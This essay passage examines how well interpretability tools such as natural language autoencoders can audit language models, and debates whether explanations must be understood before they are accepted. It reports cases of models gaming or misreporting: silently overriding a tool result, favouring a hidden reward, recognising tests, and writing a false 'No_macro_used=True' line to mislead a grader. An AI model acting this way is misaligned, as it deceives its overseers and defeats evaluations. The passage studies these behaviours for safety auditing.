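A second case from the audit has a similar gap. A user gave Claude a sum with the answer 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The readings suggested it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude processed the question and outweighed those for the tool's result.

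The readings also mentioned deception, but only when Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. For a safety audit, whether Claude planned to deceive matters more than where the number came from, but the graph, as they describe it, is evidence only about the number's origin. The conclusion that there was no plan therefore rests on the absence of certain words from the earlier readings.

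### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

An edited reading can also serve as an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it is already preparing for "rabbit" when the line ends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a reading of Claude Opus 4.6 at the same point and found rabbits all over it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one result from the other gave a direction Δ, which they added to the real activations:

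h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With α = 0.5, the change is half as large as the activations. At α = 0.5 and above, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Completely replacing the activations with the version rebuilt from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but for that model the researchers could use the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

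Adding a direction built from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" a more likely word in any context. Another experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, while a note in its instructions gave a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the readings and steered Claude with the difference, which made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did. Because the edit didn't contain the answer, they concluded that the readings had captured a belief about the situation.

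Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the state influences the choice but not that it is a belief. The added direction could act like a sentence added to the prompt announcing a penalty for even numbers, and a representation of the instructions would respond to steering just as a belief would. Their objection seems right. The experiment is also fragile, because small changes to the prompt alter how often Claude answers with an even number, and the result did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

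### How much of the text is false

The reading that the rabbit experiment was based on also includes a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a line about painting in a white jacket, neither of which is in the prompt. **Confabulations** like these, which are fluent and specific but false, are very common.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had another model check each claim in the readings against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that in this test, claims about the general theme were right 64 percent of the time, claims about named people and things 28 percent, and claims about details 24 percent. The false claims were usually related to the text. For instance, a reading of a passage on Korean historical records cited a chronicle that the passage never named.

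Claims that recurred in the readings of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes and put little weight on single statements. On average, deleting a true claim from a reading also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too unreliable to test individual claims. It should still have made the verbaliser more truthful as training went on, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

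In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for other companies' models. They gave a language model only the reading of an activation from a passage and asked it to choose the passage's real continuation from ten candidates. Separately, they had it check the reading's claims against the passage.

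| Model under study | Real continuation chosen | Claims that the passage contradicts or does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

These readings are very useful despite their inaccuracy. One passage explains that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reading gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Every name is wrong, but anyone can tell from the reading that the passage reveals somebody's real name, and that is enough to recognise the continuation.

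The right-hand column probably overstates the problem a little, because a model's activations can represent something that the passage only implies. A checker who sees only the passage would count a true report of it as unsupported.

When Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on three models, false claims and bad writing increased as the reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in its own, larger models, so the trend may depend on the model or the training. The original training signal rewards a reading only for a single best guess at the activation. Rewarding it for narrowing down the range of possible activations instead cut the share of unsupported claims in Gemma-3-12B from 77.8 to 60.8 percent, with about the same usefulness. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post about one Qwen model, reports that rewarding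 names that actually occur in the text also helps without harming the reconstruction, though such rewards can only correct claims that someone can check.

### Recognising an activation without describing it

Zhang and Turner tested a warm start made of falsehoods. They had Claude write untrue statements related to each text, used these to warm-start an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, and compared it with a normally trained one. The normal autoencoder explained 70 percent of the variance, and the one started on falsehoods explained 68 percent. Only 0.7 percent of the claims in the latter's readings were plausible. For the normal autoencoder, the figure was 7.6 percent, down from 21 percent before the main training.

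The paper acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. Even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words account for much of the score. An autoencoder whose warm start covered only the end of each text still reached 67 percent.

Training removed some kinds of nonsense. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every example, the sentence disappeared from the readings within 100 training steps. Readings have a limited length, so training drops a sentence that never changes and therefore carries no information about the activations. False statements can survive training if they vary with the text, because they then carry some information.

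Šekrst and Geld point out that a text must identify an activation to pass, but need not correctly describe what the activation does. Suppose a reading describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If so, replacing the second half with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the reading's score only to the extent that the new words shifted the reconstruction. Someone who intervened on the state could tell the two accounts apart, because they predict different effects.

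Two experiments bear this out for claims about the text:

- Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed single claims in readings of Qwen2.5-7B to false alternatives. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims. The true share must be higher, because the method also missed most cases of a topic that the activations were known to contain.
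- Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to compare accounts of an activation. The right account beat accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against a copy of itself with one claim falsified, it won 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is hard to distinguish from tossing a coin.

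All these measurements concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. An auditor can't use them to estimate how often a reading is wrong about what the model intends or believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state the same limit for their own figures.

### Agents look for the hidden objective

The exercise with the planted objective is valuable here because the correct answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original study, as auditors. The agents could talk to the audited model and, depending on the condition, use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data. Neither autoencoder was trained on the invented documents.

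Agents with the natural language autoencoder could identify the objective without any access to training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and took readings across the reply, which described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The readings also helped agents that could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. Agents using them found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

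The readings made no difference for agents that could search only the early training data, where the invented documents were. Those agents usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. They did better than agents with access to all the data, which tended to look in the wrong part. The readings also didn't help agents find many more of the model's individual habits.

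Some choices in the set-up favoured the new tool. The researchers took readings from a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. Readings from an autoencoder trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to pick. The researchers also changed the marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, so a report could score higher because of the readings themselves. This change was reasonable, since the old scheme undervalued such evidence and two authors had marked 22 reports by hand to calibrate the new one, but it makes comparisons with earlier results unreliable.

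Finally, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model being audited, so it had also learned about the invented Oxford paper. When it mentioned reward-model bias, it may have been repeating what it had learned, prompted by an activation about chocolate. This hardly matters for the exercise, because the aim was to find out what the model had learned, and a copy is good evidence of that. But it matters a great deal if the readings are supposed to explain the model's use of chocolate. One control would be to give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku that had never been trained on the documents. If the Oxford paper still came up, the readings would be evidence about the verbaliser rather than the activations.

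### Does the model know that it is being tested?

The danger Christiano has in mind is a model that recognises a test. This is easiest to notice when the model writes that it suspects one. **Unverbalised evaluation awareness** means that the model suspects a test but doesn't write that it does. In one run of Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that Kyle, the engineer about to shut it down, was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one plain-English reading of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

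Nobody can look up whether Claude believed that. With the Russian replies there were training data to find, and with the planted objective there was a known answer. For a belief that a model doesn't express, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had only indirect checks. They took readings at 50 random points in each reply and counted the reply as aware if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of them. Then they changed things that ought to make a model more or less suspicious:

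- They compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 percent of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 where Claude never wrote that it suspected anything.
- They steered the activations with a direction derived from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards that direction raised the measure and steering away lowered it.
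- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure shows only which of two situations produces more awareness. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one reading in a thousand. With 50 independent readings per reply, it would flag about 5 percent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of replies from a model that suspected nothing. If it wrongly flagged one reading in a hundred, it would flag 39 percent. The researchers therefore warn against taking a score of 20 percent to mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time.

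Šekrst and Geld agree that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but they argue that none of the three checks shows that this state is a belief. A state that tracked only how artificial a prompt is, or whether it is formatted like an exam, would also pass the first and third checks. The steering check is a little stronger because its direction comes from an explicit statement about testing. But adding that direction and then finding "testing" in the readings mostly shows that the verbaliser can report what someone has just added. The drop after steering the other way is more informative, since it suggests that something of the kind was already there.

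An auditor may not need to decide whether to call the state a belief. The auditor needs to know whether Claude would have treated a real Kyle differently, and the same interventions can address that if the auditor watches Claude's conduct as well as the readings. If removing the state made blackmail more common, the original test result would be unreliable whatever the state represents.

Sometimes a model's output supports the plain-English reading of its activations. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The readings described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, and it is hard to find a more innocent explanation for the line.

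Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to generate hypotheses and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works for ordinary behaviour, where it is least needed, because such behaviour leaves other evidence. With a real hidden objective, auditors have no known answer to check a reading against. Šekrst and Geld also worry about how the readings are presented to the public. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural language autoencoders*, has a section headed "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say", and a regulator who takes that literally could treat a reading as testimony.

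In the audit of Opus 4.6, the researchers mostly followed their own advice. Once they had found the faulty training examples, their explanation of the cause no longer depended on the readings about Russian. Their conclusions about evaluation awareness still depended on the readings, because every check used them to measure it. Those checks are evidence that the readings respond to something relevant, and they justify distrusting an evaluation on which measured awareness is high.

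The readings do not justify trusting a test just because they rarely show Claude suspecting that it is being tested. Each reading takes about 500 words or word pieces to write, so auditors can sample only parts of a long reply, and some information in the activations may be impossible to put into words. On the blackmail test, the readings showed this suspicion less often than Claude openly wrote about it. The 50 random points mostly missed the sentences where Claude did so, and even readings taken right next to those sentences did not mention the suspicion.

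## Whether an explanation must be understood before it is accepted

Plain-English readings of Claude's activations are easy to understand but often false. The developer's refusal formula was right on 99 percent of the test requests, but nobody understands it. An auditor who required explanations to be understood would reject the formula and might well accept the readings. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether this requirement is reasonable, and interpretability researchers are now having a similar argument.

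### Hempel's arguments and Trout's warning

Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation dominated the philosophy of science in the middle of the twentieth century, thought that an explanation was an argument from general laws and particular circumstances to the conclusion that the event was to be expected. For example, a pipe burst because water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full and sealed, and the night was cold enough. Hempel thought that whether anyone finds such an argument satisfying is a matter of psychology. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) points out that he did write that such an argument lets people "understand" the event. He meant only that it shows why they should have expected it.

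The refusal formula does well on this standard. The formula and the four hundred activations together imply that a refusal is highly probable, which is enough because Hempel accepted statistical arguments as well as strict deductions.

But his account counts too many things as explanations. Anyone can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, yet the shadow doesn't explain the height. The usual fix is to require that an explanation name causes. This doesn't make understanding a condition again, because people can test the direction of causation by shortening the pole and measuring the shadow. Researchers do the same kind of test on a neural network when they overwrite its activations.

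Chirimuuta thinks that neuroscientists lose some understanding when they use artificial neural networks to predict how cells in the visual and motor areas of the brain respond. The older models she examined were mostly simple sums, so a researcher could see without calculating that more light in the region that excites a visual cell would mean a stronger response. Artificial neural networks predict the cells' responses much more accurately, especially outside the laboratory's simplified conditions, but nobody can see their consequences in this way. Researchers who use them learn what response to expect but still can't say why the brain would encode a movement that way rather than another. Chirimuuta doubts that writing out a network's function in full would help much, because it would have too many non-linear terms.

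Chirimuuta's examples are less of a problem for the refusal formula than they seem. Neuroscientists built those networks to reproduce the relation between stimulus and response, and she stresses that the parts of the networks do not stand for parts of the brain. The researchers lack both a mechanism and an intuition, so her examples can't show which of the two they need. If interventions confirmed a claim about which activations cause refusals, that claim would supply at least some of the mechanism, even if nobody found it intuitive.

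Hempel dismissed the feeling of understanding as irrelevant. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, considers it a hazard, because people tend to stop looking once an explanation feels right. He traces the feeling partly to hindsight and overconfidence. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were. When asked to recall their answers three to six months after the visits, 84 percent showed hindsight bias, typically remembering their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. People who explain an event are in the same position, because they already know how it turned out.

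Evidence on overconfidence also suggests that feeling sure is a poor guide to being right. In one experiment that Trout describes, people answered questions about common causes of death and gave odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99 percent of the time, but they were right only 73 percent of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were wrong in 10 to 15 percent of cases. Physicists and economists are overconfident about their own subjects too. Ptolemy was sure that the Earth lay at the centre of the universe. Copernicus, who was roughly right, was about as confident in his own view and wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives.

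But guessing causes of death isn't explaining, and Trout simply sees no reason why explanations should be different. An experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, published the same year, supports him more directly. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account.

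People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain something than before. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People are thus worst at judging their understanding of mechanisms, which are what interpretability researchers study.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests a more charitable reading. People asked how well they know how a phone works may instead be judging, correctly, how well they know how to use it. The same confusion could arise in an audit. A researcher who can reliably make a model refuse by changing one activation knows how to operate the model, and may sincerely report knowing how it works.

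*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists share this illusion despite their expertise. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may think they know whatever they could easily look up or ask an AI about. An auditor whose AI assistant explains each feature on request would be at obvious risk of this mistake.

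### A proof that nobody can read

Mathematicians have already had to decide whether to accept an argument that no one could follow from beginning to end. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that any map on a flat surface can be coloured with four colours so that regions sharing a border have different colours. They supposed that some map needed five colours, and argued by hand that the smallest such map must contain at least one of well over a thousand small arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours checking these arrangements and found that none of them could appear in the smallest map that needs five colours, so no map needs five.

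In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He argued that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, or read it through and check it as a whole. Nobody could do that with the computer's part, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment in which someone had run a machine and reported the result. Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, so brilliant that his colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although there was better evidence that the computer was reliable.

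Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check it, not part of what makes it a proof. If so, mathematicians who use a computer have changed how they check proofs but not their idea of what a proof is.

Later events mostly supported Teller. A reader found a mistake in Appel and Haken's argument, but it was in the part they had done by hand, and they corrected it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a version of the proof that a program called Coq could check in full, including the part that people had previously checked by reading. Coq accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The core of the program, which enforces those rules, is small enough for specialists to study, and it has checked many unrelated proofs.

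The proof of the four color theorem is still far too long to survey, but people no longer have to trust the thousand hours of computing or Appel and Haken's checking by hand. They have to understand the statement of the theorem and trust the proof checker, both of which are much smaller than the proof.

The comparison suits the compact proofs about small transformers, but it works less well for the refusal formula. "Four colours are enough" has an exact meaning, but "the model refuses dangerous requests" does not, and no checker can verify that someone has defined "dangerous" sensibly. The four colour theorem also covers every possible map, whereas the formula's record covers ten thousand requests, and no equivalent of Coq exists to check that it will hold for the next one. Models, unlike maps, also change when developers retrain them, and a model might behave differently when it recognises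 a test.

The four colour theorem shows that people can have excellent grounds for accepting something they can't follow. But those grounds come from a complete deduction and a trustworthy checker, and the developer has neither. Many mathematicians would still like a proof that shows *why* four colours are enough, though not because they doubt the theorem.

### Applying an explanation to something new

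One such reason is that people who grasp an explanation can use it elsewhere. This is central to Henk de Regt's view that scientists must be able to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. That ability is different from the feeling that Trout's evidence concerns. In a published reply, de Regt criticised Trout's argument and defended a pragmatic conception of understanding that he considers relevant to knowledge.

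Chirimuuta explains why De Regt and his colleague Dennis Dieks would not count an oracle as a scientific theory, even if it predicted every observation perfectly. Scientists couldn't grasp how its predictions arise or develop a feel for what follows in a concrete situation, and they need that feel to build models. To apply the laws of motion to a swinging lamp, for instance, a physicist has to decide to ignore air resistance and treat the lamp as a single point. The laws don't determine such decisions, and someone with no idea of the laws' consequences will decide badly.

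The developer must make similar decisions about the refusal formula. Suppose the company starts accepting photographs, and a user uploads one of a handwritten request. The formula will still produce a number. Someone who understood the mechanism might know whether it depends on the meaning of the request, which a photograph preserves, or on something that only typed text produces. In the work on line-breaking, researchers used this kind of understanding to guess that inserting @@ into ordinary prose would disrupt Claude's counting.

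The first difficulty with making this a requirement is that a machine might have the ability instead of a person. A program could warn the developer when a photograph produces activations unlike any it has processed before, and ARC hopes for explanations that only an algorithm will use. De Regt could answer that somebody still has to decide which warnings to ask for, and that nobody will ask about a danger they can't imagine. That is a good answer, but deciding which warnings to ask for takes imagination more than a grasp of the formula.

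A second difficulty is that intelligibility depends on the reader. De Regt accepts this, since he ties intelligibility to scientists' skills and background knowledge. But a company could then make the same formula acceptable by hiring a more skilled employee, without learning anything about whether the formula is true. Intelligibility also doesn't help much in choosing among the many algorithms that can fit one network, as the carrying account of addition showed.

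De Regt's condition therefore seems better suited to deciding how far to rely on an explanation than to deciding whether it is correct. The formula could correctly explain how the model treats typed English requests even if no one ever understands it. For photographs, the developer would need new evidence, whereas someone who understood the mechanism well might have a reasonable expectation without it.

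### Giving reasons to other people

Auditors also have to defend their decisions to people who did not do the work, such as regulators, courts and members of the public whom a wrong decision would harm. An auditor who reports that a formula returned 0.99 has given a reason, but one that these people can do very little to challenge.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind imagines catching a model putting a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model might be scheming or merely confused. He expects that others won't respond properly unless researchers can make a rigorous case about what happened, why, and whether anyone should care.

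Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that people can believe an oracle only for outside reasons, such as its record of being right, but that interpretability researchers should believe a model's output because of what the explanation contains.

People often defend serious decisions by citing past results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they could justify this by its effects on patients. Trout notes that scientists, too, mostly defer to outside experts or textbooks when they accept an explanation from another field.

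Neither example fits the formula very well. A chemist who defers to a physicist is usually relying, directly or indirectly, on someone who understands the subject in detail, and nobody understands the formula that way. Aspirin is closer, because at first nobody understood how it worked. But later patients were much like earlier ones, and aspirin works the same way inside a clinical trial as outside it. An auditor can't assume that a language model's later inputs will be like the earlier ones, or that the model will behave the same way when it is being tested.

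Auditors who have a duty to give reasons are also tempted to give intuitive ones. A regulator will find "this feels like a constructed scenario" far more persuasive than a table of interventions, and Trout's evidence suggests that the regulator will then stop asking questions. Auditors do have to give reasons, but they can do so by describing what researchers changed inside the model, what they predicted and how often they were right. The regulator needs to understand that evidence, which is easier than understanding the mechanism.

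### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

Whether an explanation must be understood before it is accepted would matter less if people could eventually understand every explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term **Principle of Explanatory Optimism** for the hope that this is possible.

The paper starts with two sets of concepts, those a machine uses and those a person understands. The machine uses some concepts that people don't understand. People may be able to learn some of these with effort, a good translation or a clever explanation. Any that remain are **alien concepts**, which help cause the machine's behaviour but which people can never comprehend. The strong form of the principle holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a machine, and the weak form that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some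 "explanatory complexity class", which the paper leaves for others to define.

This idea is modelled on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can do whatever another can, given enough time and memory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would like to show that people can likewise explain any intelligence of a comparable class, given enough time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. They offer no argument that this is true and invite others to formalise and prove it.

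Even if the claim is true, it guarantees less than it might seem to. A person with unlimited time and paper could work through every connection in a network and still have no intuitive understanding of it. The weak form of the claim also leaves another gap, because the part that people can't understand might be the dangerous part.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that if the principle is false, researchers who went into interpretability for safety should consider other work. They also describe a future in which people live in a world built on mathematical and scientific knowledge that machines have but no person understands.

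However, none of the four conditions in their own definition of a mechanistic explanation involves a human reader. The explanation must concern the model itself instead of the software around it, refer to real parts, give a causal chain without gaps, and be open to refutation. An account in alien concepts could meet all four conditions, and people could test it by intervening on the parts it refers to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that they also regard explanations as a kind of compression that helps someone understand. The dispute would then be partly about what "explanation" means. In practice, an auditor who insisted on understanding would have to ignore even correct explanations in alien concepts, and would judge the model on less evidence.

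*The Flatland Fallacy* similarly argues that psychologists favour simplistic explanations partly because these produce a feeling of understanding, and that the limits of human psychology should not constrain what their science produces.

### What four grandmasters learned

Experiments can help show how many concepts are alien to people, since people's intuition can improve. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to teach people chess ideas they may never have had. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person.

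The researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They treated each direction as a possible concept and kept it only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and it seemed to be poorly represented in human games. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same type. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

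The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without verbal definitions, and became better at predicting a superhuman program's moves. This supports de Regt's view that intelligibility depends on training. It also suggests that when an auditor objects that nobody finds an explanation intuitive, the explanation may sometimes become intuitive with training.

But the study had only four players, and some of their improvement could have come from general familiarity with AlphaZero's style. The filter is a bigger limitation because it was designed to remove concepts that a weaker network failed to learn, and any alien concepts were probably among those. The study therefore shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts, but not how many they could never learn.

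The grandmasters also learned about chess and got better at anticipating AlphaZero's moves without finding out how it computes them. Someone who studied thousands of the refusal formula's verdicts might similarly learn to predict them, which would help in spotting a mistake in the developer's code. But that person would have learned from the same kinds of request as the formula was, so they might be no better than the formula at handling photographs.

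### Networks built to be read

Another possibility is to change the networks instead of people's intuition. OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero (about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models). Each unit then has only a few connections, so there are fewer paths to trace.

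One task was to close a quoted string in Python with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. An early layer has one unit that is active on any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Much later, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the current position. The model then outputs the matching mark. A reader can predict without calculation that reversing the sign of the second unit should make the model close a double quotation with a single mark.

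*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the search for complete explanations, measures the field's progress against a 2022 circuit for sentences about who gave something to whom. That circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads, though the behaviour is also simple. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ. But the OpenAI researchers also compared sparse and ordinary models on the same tasks and found that the sparse ones had much smaller circuits at a similar level of general ability.

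By one estimate, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability. At that rate, a training run that costs 10 million dollars for an ordinary model would cost between 1 and 10 billion dollars for a sparse one. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the problem of keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained unsolved.

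Chirimuuta would have expected something like this, since she argues that prediction and intelligibility conflict whenever the system under study has many complicated, non-linear dependencies. She doesn't think the conflict is universal, and cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has found readable models that match opaque ones on some practical decisions. If the conflict is as severe for language models as the OpenAI figures suggest, a company that insisted on a readable model would have to accept a much weaker one. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models already have one main function, some of that loss may be unnecessary, although readable neurons don't guarantee a readable circuit.

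OpenAI's researchers also have preliminary results from using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. That would be much cheaper than replacing the ordinary model, but it again leaves open whether the two models compute the answer in the same way.

### Judging an explanation by its use

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for complete understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, describes a shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse engineering to work on specific safety problems. The team was disappointed by the progress of the ambitious work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act in complex environments and reason at length.

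Under the new approach, researchers choose a meaningful goal on the way to safe AI, which they call a North Star. They then choose a **proxy task**, which they can measure today and which tracks progress towards that goal. Examples include finding the hidden aim of a model built to have one, or predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. They try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

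In his talk, Nanda gave two reasons for the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero percent for misalignment on Anthropic's tests because it realised they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the activations for a prompt about being tested, subtracted those for a prompt about talking to a real user, and used the difference to make the model stop treating the tests as tests. They could then evaluate it again. Attempts to fully understand the model had contributed nothing to this.

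The other reason was his team's work on sparse autoencoders. The researchers spent months trying to improve scores for how well an autoencoder rebuilt activations in readable terms, and he thinks they learned little from it. When they switched to practical tasks, they found that autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than much simpler methods at detecting a concept the researchers had in mind.

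Under this approach, an auditor can consider an explanation good enough if relying on it works better than the alternatives for the task at hand, whether or not anyone understands it. The approach also rules out explanations that people find illuminating but can't use.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that scoring research this way will push researchers away from seeking understanding. Interpretability methods take a lot of resources, but researchers have to compare them with less demanding methods that never look inside the model. The methods that survive are the ones that do well in this comparison, even if they teach nobody anything. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post worried that a generation of researchers might give up on scientific breakthroughs before knowing what it had given up. Another replied that some people believe the incremental approach can substantially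 reduce the risk.

Nanda lets researchers on DeepMind's team explore freely, but after about two weeks he asks them to find a measurable task that could confirm what they think they have discovered. He also relies less on any single explanation than the critics imply. According to Wiblin (2025), who interviewed him in July 2025, the aim is to pick up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time and use other techniques to fill in the gaps. If the two figures multiply, about a fifth of what the model represents would still go unnoticed.

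Success on a task doesn't show that an explanation is true. A parasite feature, for example, gives very good control over a model's output, but an explanation based on it misdescribes how the model produces that output. This hardly matters for debugging. It matters more for a claim that a model has no plan to deceive anyone, because nobody has a proxy task that closely resembles the real case. The only deceptive models people can test are those they built or caught.

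Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, offer a broader version of the pragmatic view. They doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists, similarly, can study the same animal through its organs, cells or molecules. They would judge each division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree in part, holding that the best explanation depends on its user's purpose and that people can interpret a network only to some chosen degree of precision. But choosing a purpose doesn't make every answer equally true. A biologist can choose to study cells or organs, which are both real, and still be wrong about them.

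### Doubts that any explanation will be short enough

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the search for mechanisms is likely to fail altogether. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), they compare a language model to the weather. Meteorologists study large-scale patterns instead of following every molecule in the atmosphere, because this works better in a system with so many weak and non-linear connections.

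Their main argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. An explanation of the whole model that people could grasp would therefore have to be around a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if such a short explanation were possible, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model.

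They also point to the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they used different texts. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding which parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, were involved in one task. Those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott described the returns on a decade of effort as "roughly nonexistent".

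That judgement now looks too harsh. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, researchers used interpretability tools to find the faulty training examples behind the Russian replies. Williams and colleagues also reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because a mechanism can have large parts as well as small ones. A doctor can explain how the heart pumps blood without mentioning molecules. The argument about size applies only to a short explanation of everything a model does, whereas the circuit for closing quotation marks is short because it explains one behaviour.

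Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in those cases. An explanation short enough to understand will tend to leave them out. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that people trying to explain things look for general patterns and may overlook exceptions.

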